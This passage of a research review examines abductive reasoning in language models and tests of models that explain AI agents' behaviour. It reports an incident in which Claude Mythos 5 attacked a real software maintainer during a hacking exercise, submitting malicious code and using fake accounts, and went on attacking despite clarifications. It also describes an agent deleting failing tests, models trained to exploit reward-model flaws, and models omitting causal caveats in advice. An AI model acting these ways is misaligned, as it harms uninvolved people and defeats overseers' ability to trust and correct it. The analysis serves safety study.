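They then checked how much the actual odds of the hypothesis being true differed after such a change. Every model changed its confidence too much, especially Qwen3 30B without reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large. A result that moved its confidence from 50 to 91 per cent should on average have moved it only to about 57. On DeReLab, by contrast, GPT-5.1 barely reacted to facts that undermined its answer, so models do not consistently react too much or too little to new evidence.

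The models also disagreed with biologists about which results matter. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to drugs that work the same way as the one in question, and Opus 5 preferred broad summaries to specific measurements. Some Qwen-based models gave more weight to results that came early. The biologists ranked types of evidence by relevance but did not estimate probabilities, so there is no human baseline for the forecasts.

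Finally, the models had to choose which of 16 experiments to see first. The best frontier model's choices gained at most 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0, a version of Qwen3, to give accurate probabilities. A program then used Ibis0 to calculate each experiment's expected information gain and chose the experiment with the highest, which gained 0.155 bits. When asked to choose directly, Ibis0 did no better than the other models. As with the blicket detector, the improvement came from a procedure that explicitly compared the possible outcomes.

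The size of that advantage is less certain, because Igoe and colleagues measured every gain by how much Ibis0's own beliefs changed, which favors a program that chooses experiments to change those beliefs. When they instead tracked how quickly belief in the right answer rose, the program was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.

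## Whether matching answers come from matching reasoning

GPT-4 sorted coloured shapes about as accurately as people did, even when the rule it stated was wrong. Two reasoners can agree on nearly every case and still reason differently. Suppose one neighbour concludes that it rained if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler is off, while another concludes that it rained whenever the lawn is wet. Their answers will differ only when the sprinkler is on.

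Matching answers are weak evidence of matching reasoning unless a difference in reasoning would have changed the answers. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the test was unlikely to expose the claim's flaws. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues complain in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that researchers who compare neural networks with people often neglect this principle. Besides answers, researchers have compared how much effort problems take and which mistakes people and models make. They have also studied what models write while reasoning and what happens inside them.

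### Whether the same problems take longer

In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared how long people took to solve seven kinds of problem with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering. MIT News reports that arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another, took the most of each. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1 the correlation between time and tokens averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and reached 0.97 across the seven kinds. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost any solver that writes out its steps will write more for a grid puzzle than for a sum.

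Arthur extended the comparison to abduction, using 160 items from the ART story test. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of them. Longer items take longer to read, and the correlation between an item's length and people's response time was 0.67. If models also write more about longer items, tokens and times will rise together for that reason alone. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part of the relationship that length can account for:

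r(time, tokens, given length) = [r(time, tokens) − r(time, length) × r(tokens, length)] / √[(1 − r(time, length)²) × (1 − r(tokens, length)²)]

Suppose a model's token counts correlated at 0.6 with length. Length alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.40 (0.67 × 0.6) between tokens and times. If the observed correlation were also 0.40, the partial correlation would be zero. The actual partial correlations were all above zero.

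| | Partial correlation with human response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.55 | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.36 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.23 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 | 83.8% |
| People | – | 78.8% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains. After controlling for length, gpt-oss-120b's token counts explain about 30 per cent of the variation in people's times, and DeepSeek-V3's explain 4 per cent. V3 is the only one of the eight models that is not a reasoning model, but the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance. Some of the low figures reflect noise, since running a model once is like timing one person once. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b at its recommended temperature, its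 correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

Arthur argues that abduction is a better test of shared effort than deduction. A model could learn which forms of syllogism are hard and write more about them without searching any harder, whereas the form of an ART item doesn't show how difficult it is. That seems right, but it rules out only one shortcut. Two almost equally plausible hypotheses probably take longer to compare by any method, so people and models could both spend more effort on the same items while reasoning differently. Arthur claims only that the correlation shows people and models find some of the same items demanding, and it does show that.

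Hu and Wang summarise three critiques of the original study that appeared in 2026, one of them by Yueqing Hu. Marin Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not imply similar mechanisms, comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel further, but one uses wings and the other an engine. Ivan Vankov and colleagues changed gpt-oss-120b's effort setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suggested that token counts reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu objected that the text may help a model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real but does not imply a shared algorithm.

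Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on the effort setting, using two gpt-oss models and six tasks. The correlations hardly differed between low, medium and high effort. But the setting also made little difference to how much the models wrote, so the result does not show what a large change in effort would do. In arithmetic, the models wrote more about the harder sums, such as those with an extra number or a digit to carry, in 47 of 48 comparisons. A fixed habit of wordiness would not explain this, but any step-by-step method would. Arthur found that high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 54 to 69 per cent on the third of abductive ART items that people found hardest.

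Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and found a difference that these correlations don't show. On a given ARC puzzle, people who solved it took about 27 per cent longer than people who failed, while models that failed wrote more than models that solved it. Some people apparently gave up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the typical participant made only 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Both differences went in the same direction on short stories that called for a causal judgement, though the human difference could be due to chance. Results on a third task were mixed, and each model made only five to eight errors on it. Each model also tried each problem only once, so nobody knows whether a single model writes more when it fails a problem than when it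 solves it.

Token counts also correlate with some human measures better than others. In ProbCOPA, the study of everyday predictions, Kamath and colleagues found that Gemini 3 wrote more about items on which people's ratings varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. The highest correlation between any model's token counts and people's response times was only 0.25. The models seem to write more when a question is open to dispute, and those are not always the questions that people take longer to answer. The link with response time does extend beyond reasoning puzzles. *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found it for three frontier models on moderation decisions.

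### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

DeepSeek-R1 missed 17 of Arthur's 160 items. People chose the official answer 47.8 per cent of the time on those 17 items and 82.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Arthur takes such shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning about the stories, because models that had memorised the test should have scored close to 100 per cent.

A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose that all items are equally hard and people pick the better hypothesis 80 per cent of the time. On an item whose key is reversed, they would score 20 per cent. If nine of R1's 17 misses had reversed keys and the other eight were ordinary items, people would average (9 × 20 + 8 × 80) / 17, or 48 per cent. Nine reversed keys in 160 items would therefore be enough to explain R1's result without any shared difficulty.

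Faulty keys would strengthen the case against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the key would have repeated its mistakes. But they would weaken the case for human-like errors, because the people and the model would both have been right. The errors also don't rule out partial memorisation, and Arthur accepts that the models may have seen ART items in training. About 30 people answered each item, so the existing data could help show whether an item has a reversed key or is hard. If the key is reversed, most people should agree with one another and disagree with the key, whereas a hard item should divide them.

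Mistakes are more informative when a theory of human reasoning predicts them. The erotetic theory ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), developed by the philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues, holds that people treat information as raising questions and try to answer them as directly as possible. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) illustrate the theory with a problem about a hand of cards. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It contains an ace. What follows?

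Most people wrongly conclude that there is a queen. The hand could contain a king, a jack and an ace but no queen. According to the theory, people treat the first sentence as a question about whether the hand has an ace and a queen or a king and a jack. They then treat "there is an ace" as the answer. Because it matches the first option, they drop the second and conclude that there is a queen. Someone who considered that the king-and-jack hand might also contain an ace would have three options: ace and queen; king, jack and ace; and king and jack without an ace. Learning that there is an ace would rule out only the last, so they could not conclude that there is a queen.

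The theory explains good inferences in the same way. In modus ponens, it also treats one premise as a question and the other as its answer, but the conclusion still holds when further questions are raised. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica therefore expected that a model could learn human fallacies even from text in which people mostly reason well. They gave 61 problems to three OpenAI models in 2023.

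| | Correct answer | Fallacy that the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 34% |

If no answer counted as both correct and a predicted fallacy, the predicted fallacies made up 41 per cent of GPT-3's errors and 94 per cent of GPT-4's.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. A program generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and set them in unfamiliar scenes, such as an alchemist studying cosmic dust. Across 38 models, the share of a model's errors that the theory predicted tended to rise with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.36.

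The share of a model's errors that are human-like can rise even as the model makes fewer errors. Suppose that a weak model makes 60 mistakes in 100 problems and the theory predicts 12 of them. A stronger model makes 20, and the theory predicts 8. The share has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, although the stronger model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. One would expect this pattern if models lose their haphazard errors sooner than the tempting ones.

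On Richardson and colleagues' problems, though, the stronger models were no more accurate than the weaker ones, and average accuracy was 41 per cent. The scoring may partly explain the lack of difference, because any valid consequence of the premises counted as correct, even a premise repeated word for word. The problems were also chosen because the theory predicted errors on them, so they are a poor guide to how often models go wrong in general.

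Other tests suggest that the most accurate models resemble people less. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday causal problems to people and language models. People averaged 71 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 and GPT-5.2 scored 87. These two models' answers matched people's less closely than weaker models' answers did, because they avoided common human mistakes. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported in 2023 that such biases disappeared in ChatGPT. These findings are compatible with the erotetic results, since a model that makes few mistakes can still make mostly the ones people make.

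The theory also predicts that the order of the premises matters, because "there is an ace" can only answer a question that has already been raised. People make the error in the card problem less often when the ace comes first. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, between 20 and 88 per cent of each model's fallacies turned into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for most models. This is better evidence of a human-like process than the share of errors, because the order of the premises does not affect what logically follows from them. However, Richardson and colleagues make no claim about mechanism, and the models might have learned the pattern from human text without going through the steps that the theory describes.

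### What models write before answering

A model's chain of thought appears to record its reasoning steps directly. Kamath and colleagues read 100 chains that models wrote about ProbCOPA items and found that 90 explicitly considered alternatives. For example, when asked how likely it was that someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped it up, Kimi K2 noted that they might instead have replaced the tube or gone to a repair shop. This resembles the search for counterexamples in Johnson-Laird and Byrne's theory of mental models. But nobody asked the human participants to think aloud, so we don't know whether they considered the same alternatives. The models' lack of middling ratings also makes it unclear how much considering alternatives affected their ratings.

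Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One test is to change the text of the chain and see whether the answer changes. Arthur mentions a 2024 study in which meaningless filler tokens could replace a chain of thought on some tasks. If a model improves after writing out its reasoning, that is therefore not enough to show that the content of the reasoning caused the improvement.

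Another test is to change the order of the questions, as Sadhu and colleagues did with DeReLab. Some models had apparently based their judgements of new evidence on their answers about the claim, even though the judgements looked like reasons for those answers.

A group at Arizona State University goes further and objects to treating these texts as reasoning at all. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) quotes researchers who point out that text resembling human scratch work need not serve the same purposes. The Decoder reports the Arizona State group's view that developers could even use intermediate steps that make no sense, as long as they improve the answers. Work that Hu and Wang describe shows that models can copy the form of reasoning text without its function. Smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning text of larger ones still wrote at length, but the average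 correlation between token counts and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

A chain of thought may still be useful evidence, but an overseer can treat it as testimony, which needs checking against what the model does. People's explanations of their own reasoning are also unreliable, as de Varda and colleagues point out, and some of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants defended wrong answers.

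### What happens inside a model

Studdiford and Lupyan checked this more directly by changing the activity inside models. They tested 142 people and 46 models on short scenes, such as one in which soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. For some questions, they asked for the outcome, such as whether the soup gets warmer or colder. For others, they gave the outcome and asked for the missing circumstance, a simple form of abduction. For example, if the soup got colder, was it on the stove or on the table? People did well when reasoning back from the outcome but often failed when predicting it.

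The official answer to the first question is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove. Small changes that should not matter greatly changed people's answers. With coffee on the table, 79 per cent answered correctly, but fewer than 1 per cent did with stew. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, was even more sensitive to such changes.

To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on a sentence like "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced one head's activity with its activity from a slightly different sentence. They classed the head as sensitive to content if swapping "painting" for "mountain" changed the model's output, and as sensitive to the abstract relation if swapping "North" for "South" did. They then switched off the most sensitive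 heads of each kind. The model's match with people dropped much more when they switched off content-sensitive heads than when they switched off random heads. Switching off relation-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off random ones. The pattern held across 15 models.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching makes the models' answers human-like and that people also rely on it heavily. Experiments support the first conclusion, although removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so the answers may have become less human-like partly because the models were more badly damaged. The second conclusion rests on the assumption that similar answers come from a similar process, which remains in doubt because no one examined people's internal processing.

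The answer "warmer" for the stew could also come from a defeasible inference about Ali's purpose. People usually turn on a stove to heat something, and stew is a more likely candidate than coffee. Someone who answers "warmer" may have assumed that Ali was about to put the pot on the stove, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention it. This inference depends on the content because people's purposes do. Adding "Ali leaves the stew where it is" would help distinguish the two explanations. People who had inferred a purpose should change their answer, while people responding to the association between stew and stoves should mostly keep it.

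### Whether models only appear to reason abductively

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, hold that language models produce text that looks abductive without making abductive inferences. Models learn from vast amounts of writing in which people notice something, suggest explanations and choose one, so they can produce text with the same structure. In the paper's invented example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is most likely. This looks like the result of comparing the two hypotheses, but nothing in the user's description favours the battery.

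Floridi and colleagues are strongest on what should happen after someone thinks of a hypothesis. A good investigator compares it with the evidence, looks for more and sometimes concludes that there isn't enough to decide. They argue that a model with no outside tools cannot check its explanation against the world and tends to offer one even when none is justified. High scores do not refute this, because a student who has seen enough worked examples can solve another of the same kind without understanding it. Problems that avoid the familiar wording are more revealing.

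The evidence from such cases is mixed. *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026) reports a test in which a model received the same numerical evidence with meaningful variable names and with coded ones. The model reliably chose the correct causal structure when the names were meaningful but often failed when they were coded. In the collider studies, however, replacing the names with random strings changed most models' answers very little. GPT-5 also solved most of the detector's "and" games, so at least one newer model can gather evidence and use it to reject a hypothesis when the task allows.

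The argument that models merely predict likely words is weaker, because it doesn't address how a model works out which words are likely. To predict the culprit's name on the last page of a detective story, a system might have to compare the suspects. Finding out whether it does requires experiments like those on attention heads.

Floridi and colleagues say that when a model arrives at the same hypothesis as a person by a different process, the difference may matter for whether the hypothesis is justified but perhaps not for its content. A defender of models can go further by comparing them to calculators, which people accept because they are reliable, even though they don't add as people do. On this view, if a model usually finds the right explanation, gives it a sensible probability and withdraws it when a defeater turns up, it does what its users need from abduction, whatever we call the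 process.

This reply is convincing when people have tested the model on the kind of case they will use it for. Otherwise, they have to judge whether a new case is similar enough to the tested ones, and knowing how the model reaches its answers helps them do so. While the sprinkler is broken, the neighbour who checks it and the neighbour who always says "rain" are equally reliable. Once it is repaired, only the neighbour who checks will still be reliable, and nobody could tell which neighbour that is from their past answers alone.

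## Tests of models that explain an AI system's behaviour

The most direct way to test whether a model can oversee another AI system is to give it a record of what that system did and ask it to explain the behaviour. Researchers can score the answer fairly easily when they ask where a failure began, but scoring is much harder when they ask what the system was trying to do.

### What an overseer has to infer

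An overseer usually works from a transcript, which contains the instructions the system received, what it wrote and what it did. Suppose a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks by running programs) has to make software pass its tests and deletes a test that keeps failing. The transcript shows the deletion but not the reason for it.

| Explanation | What it means here | A fact that would count against it |
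|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent meant to delete a different file. | It checked the file's name just before deleting it. |
| Unclear instruction | Nobody said that the tests had to stay. | The instructions said not to change the tests. |
| False belief | The agent thought the test was out of date. | It had just read a note saying that the test was current. |
| Unwanted aim | The agent wanted a passing result, even if the software was broken. | It reported the deletion at once and offered to restore the file. |

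Each explanation is a hypothesis that an overseer reaches by abduction, and the facts in the last column are possible defeaters. None of these facts is decisive. An agent can misread a note, and an agent with an unwanted aim might admit what it did because it expects someone to notice. Other defeaters only undercut the evidence. If the agent wrote "this test looks obsolete" before deleting the test, that supports the explanation that it held a false belief. If it writes the same sentence before every deletion, the sentence is nearly worthless as evidence, though the agent may still have believed it.

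Evidence that an agent made a mistake would normally make an unwanted aim a less likely explanation of its behaviour, but both explanations can be true. An agent that wants a passing result might persuade itself that the test is obsolete. Its aim would then have caused its false belief, so confirming that it held the belief would not rule out the aim.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Many AI systems consist of several agents that pass work to one another. When the final answer is wrong, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to be found as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of logs in which a model identifies exactly that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent, which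 is easier because one agent may act many times.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first of these tests, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, some designed by hand and others generated by an algorithm. Each failure comes with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written explanation. Early results in identifying the decisive step were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original accuracies as 25.5 per cent on one part of the dataset and 8.8 per cent on the other.

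Scores have since risen. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 with a simple step-by-step method and with its new method, adaptive influence graphs.

| Claude Opus 5 | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, hand-designed systems | Right agent, hand-designed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
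| Step by step | 42% | 54% | 26% | 59% |
| Influence graphs | 55% | 71% | 29% | 64% |

Even with the better method, Opus 5 missed the decisive step in more than two thirds of the failures from hand-designed systems. It found the step in 17 of 58 logs, only two more than with the other method.

A stronger model made little difference. With influence graphs, the much older Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step in 54 per cent of the logs from generated systems, one percentage point behind Opus 5. We would expect a larger gap if the task mainly required better reasoning. The logs may lack information that an overseer needs, or some of the labels may be disputable.

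Labels are likely to be disputable because a failure can have several causes. Suppose a planning agent asks for "the latest sales figures", a search agent returns last year's, and a checking agent approves them. One annotator might blame the vague request, another the search and a third the check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that annotators can reasonably disagree, because they make different assumptions about how the system should have worked. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore keeps several annotators' judgements and also assesses the reasons a model gives. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a less ambitious remedy alongside exact scoring, which is to accept an answer within a few steps of the label. This helps with near misses but not when annotators blame different agents for different reasons.

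A model can also score well without understanding the failure. If the decisive error came at the second step in 30 per cent of a benchmark's logs, a program that always answered "step two" would score 30 per cent without reading the logs. *Structural Baselines* therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based only on a step's position.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, does not rely on annotators' opinions. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The method is an improvement because a run that succeeds without the error and fails with it shows that the error made the difference. However, each failure has a single inserted cause, while an overseer will also meet failures that build up from several small problems. A model might also learn to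 recognise errors that look out of place, which an agent's own errors may not.

Engineers have long faced a similar problem when ordinary software fails. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 335 failures from three large business systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5, solved 11 per cent, even with an agent built for the task. That score is too old to be good evidence about current models, but the benchmark shows how much evidence an overseer may have to search before comparing explanations.

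### Finding a hidden objective

Nobody can read off a system's aims the way an annotator can find a faulty step in a log. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave a model an unwanted aim themselves, so that they would know what it was. They taught the model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about. This is a good reason to say that it had an objective, because a model that had merely picked up habits would have shown only the ones that training had rewarded.

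Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using evidence that included the model's behaviour, training data and internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it. This suggests that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify an objective, but the comparison is weak because only one team was restricted in this way.

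Anthropic later gave the same problem to an automated investigator, described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigation found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent, perhaps because different investigations produced different hypotheses. The results are only roughly comparable with those of the human teams, who worked under different conditions, and newer models may do much better.

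Success in these audits is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because there was always something to find. Suppose an investigator reports a hidden objective in 80 per cent of the models that have one and 10 per cent of those that don't. If half of all models have one, 89 per cent of its reports will be right, but if only one model in a hundred does, about 7 per cent will be. A fair test of an overseer therefore needs to include many models with no hidden objective.

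### Explanations that justify a wrong action

Some developers attach a language model to an agent to explain the agent's actions to a human operator. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested whether such explanations reveal when the agent goes wrong. Their agent was a statistical program that tracked electricity demand in Germany and raised, lowered or held generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each received the latest reading, the agent's estimates of demand and its action, and explained the action in one sentence.

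For each model, the researchers picked 20 occasions when the agent acted wrongly. They counted an action as wrong if it went in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the agent's own planning had a better option in the other direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models typically described the action as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast.

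The figures of 80 to 95 per cent are imprecise because each model was tested on only 20 cases. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 58 to 92 per cent, and the difference between them and Gemini could easily be due to chance. The researchers had no record of how they chose the cases, and they settled on the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models might behave differently.

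The wording of the task probably raised the figures too. Raval and colleagues asked the model to explain why the agent chose the action, told it to concentrate on practical implications instead of the mathematics, and presented the action as deliberate. This presupposes that there was a sensible reason. They defend the wording as typical of real systems, but they did not try the obvious alternative of asking whether the action fitted the evidence.

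Another difficulty in counting these explanations as failures is that the models may have had no way to tell that an action was wrong. They saw a forecast of demand but not the demand that followed, and they never saw how the agent's planner had scored its options. An explanation can also be correct even if the action was wrong. If the agent lowered generation because it trusted a bad forecast, an overseer should say that it was following the forecast. That explanation would be misleading only if it implied that the agent had decided well.

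In a separate experiment, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to each of ten consecutive demand readings. None of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned that anything was wrong. When one reading was 52,780 megawatts instead of 52,180, GPT-4o attributed the agent's response to a routine rise in demand.

This experiment avoids the problem of a question that assumes a good reason for a wrong action, but the false readings may have been too hard to spot. The agent's estimates were already off by about 400 megawatts on average, and the models saw one moment at a time, so they could not notice a pattern across the ten readings. A simple statistical alarm run on the same data would show whether the models missed something obvious. Either way, an operator relying on these explanations would have had no warning, because the models explained the agent's response without questioning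 the evidence it responded to.

### Caution that disappears when someone asks for advice

An overseer's employer will often want advice as well as an explanation of what happened. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether asking for advice makes models less careful about inferring causes. He wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI, each with data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one, companies that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted to cut meetings.

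Two Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every scenario ten times in an academic version and ten times in a practical one, giving 480 answers. Okumura asked the models to examine the causal relationships in the academic version, and to give advice that a manager could present at a meeting in the practical version. He counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a control group. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which he asked the models to reconsider each practical answer "from the perspective of causal relationships".

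| Cautious answers | Academic | Practical | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The models could evidently identify the problems with the data, but usually left them out of their advice. Almost all the cautious practical answers came from one scenario, which asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, which asked for something like a proposal or a way to explain the benefits, only one answer in 200 was cautious.

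It is less clear that asking for practical advice caused the drop. The academic version and the request to reconsider both mentioned causal relationships, while the practical version did not, so the models may have discussed causes just because the prompt mentioned them. A request for practical advice that also mentioned causes would separate the two explanations. Okumura also used Opus 4.7 to score the answers, including its own. He checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90 per cent of them, but all 50 were for Opus 4.7's practical answers.

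No people answered these questions, and a human consultant might leave out the same warnings. The scenarios were about business, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model would explain an AI agent's behaviour. Still, someone who asks an overseer "How do we stop the agent from deleting tests?" has already assumed that the agent is at fault. It would be safer to ask first what the transcript shows about the cause, and then ask separately for a remedy.

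### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

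Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation was that it attacked a real person because it falsely believed the person was simulated. When Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the incident in August, AISI's researchers still did not know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

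Anthropic had already accepted the same explanation for some similar incidents and then withdrawn it. In those incidents, a testing partner had wrongly told Claude models that they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

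Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the false-belief explanation for the AISI incident by replaying the run with different information. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from each version of the summary in a simulated environment. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, with 25 replays each. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer and the attack.

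With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it attacked just as often as before, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every replay. When the investigators then added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

### Which explanations survive

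If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, convincing it that the maintainer was real should have made it attack less often. Its attack rate stayed steady, which weakens the simple false-belief explanation but doesn't affect the other explanations in the same way.

| Explanation | What the replays should show if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated. | Fewer attacks once it learns that the maintainer is real | No fewer attacks |
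| Nobody had clearly told it not to attack. | Few attacks after an explicit order | 22 of 25 replays without an attack |
| It wanted to harm the maintainer. | Attacks that continue despite an order to stop | Attacks in only 3 of 25 replays |
| It wanted to finish its task and gave too little weight to harm. | Attacks that continue despite evidence of harm | No fewer attacks |

The results fit the last explanation best, and Järviniemi and colleagues also think that Mythos 5 was probably driven by completing its task. The results only partly support the unclear-instruction explanation. A clear order made a large difference, but one of the 16 clarifications had already said that the maintainer was not one of the exercise's authorised targets, and Mythos 5 ignored it. A model also shouldn't need an explicit order to refrain from attacking a stranger.

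The false-belief explanation may still be right, because the investigators changed what Mythos 5 said when they questioned it, which may not be what it assumed while it worked. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, they also asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Little in the new evidence supported that change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the evidence and found that it counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, and supported a connection in only one. So Mythos 5 may well have held a false belief, but its own pursuit of the task had helped to produce that belief, as when the coding agent persuades itself that a test is obsolete.

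Mythos 5's arguments support this reading. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

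The investigators say that the file is equally well explained by a human developer who uses an AI assistant. This is slightly too strong, because planted targets might have such a file more often than real projects do, but the file would still be weak evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of the accounts Mythos 5 might find were planted, and that all of those had the file, as did a fifth of real developers' projects. By Bayes' rule, finding the file would raise the probability of a planted target only from 1 to about 5 per cent. Like many people, Mythos 5 neglected P(e | not-h), here the chance that a real developer's project has such a file.

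All the invalid arguments the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which was also the conclusion that let the attack continue. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. The evidence would be stronger if the right answer had varied. Because the maintainer was real, a bad argument for "simulated" led to a false conclusion and was easy to notice, but the investigators might have missed an equally bad argument for "real". Running the same test with a target that really was part of the exercise would help to settle this. A general lack of ability does not explain the invalid arguments, though, since Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did.

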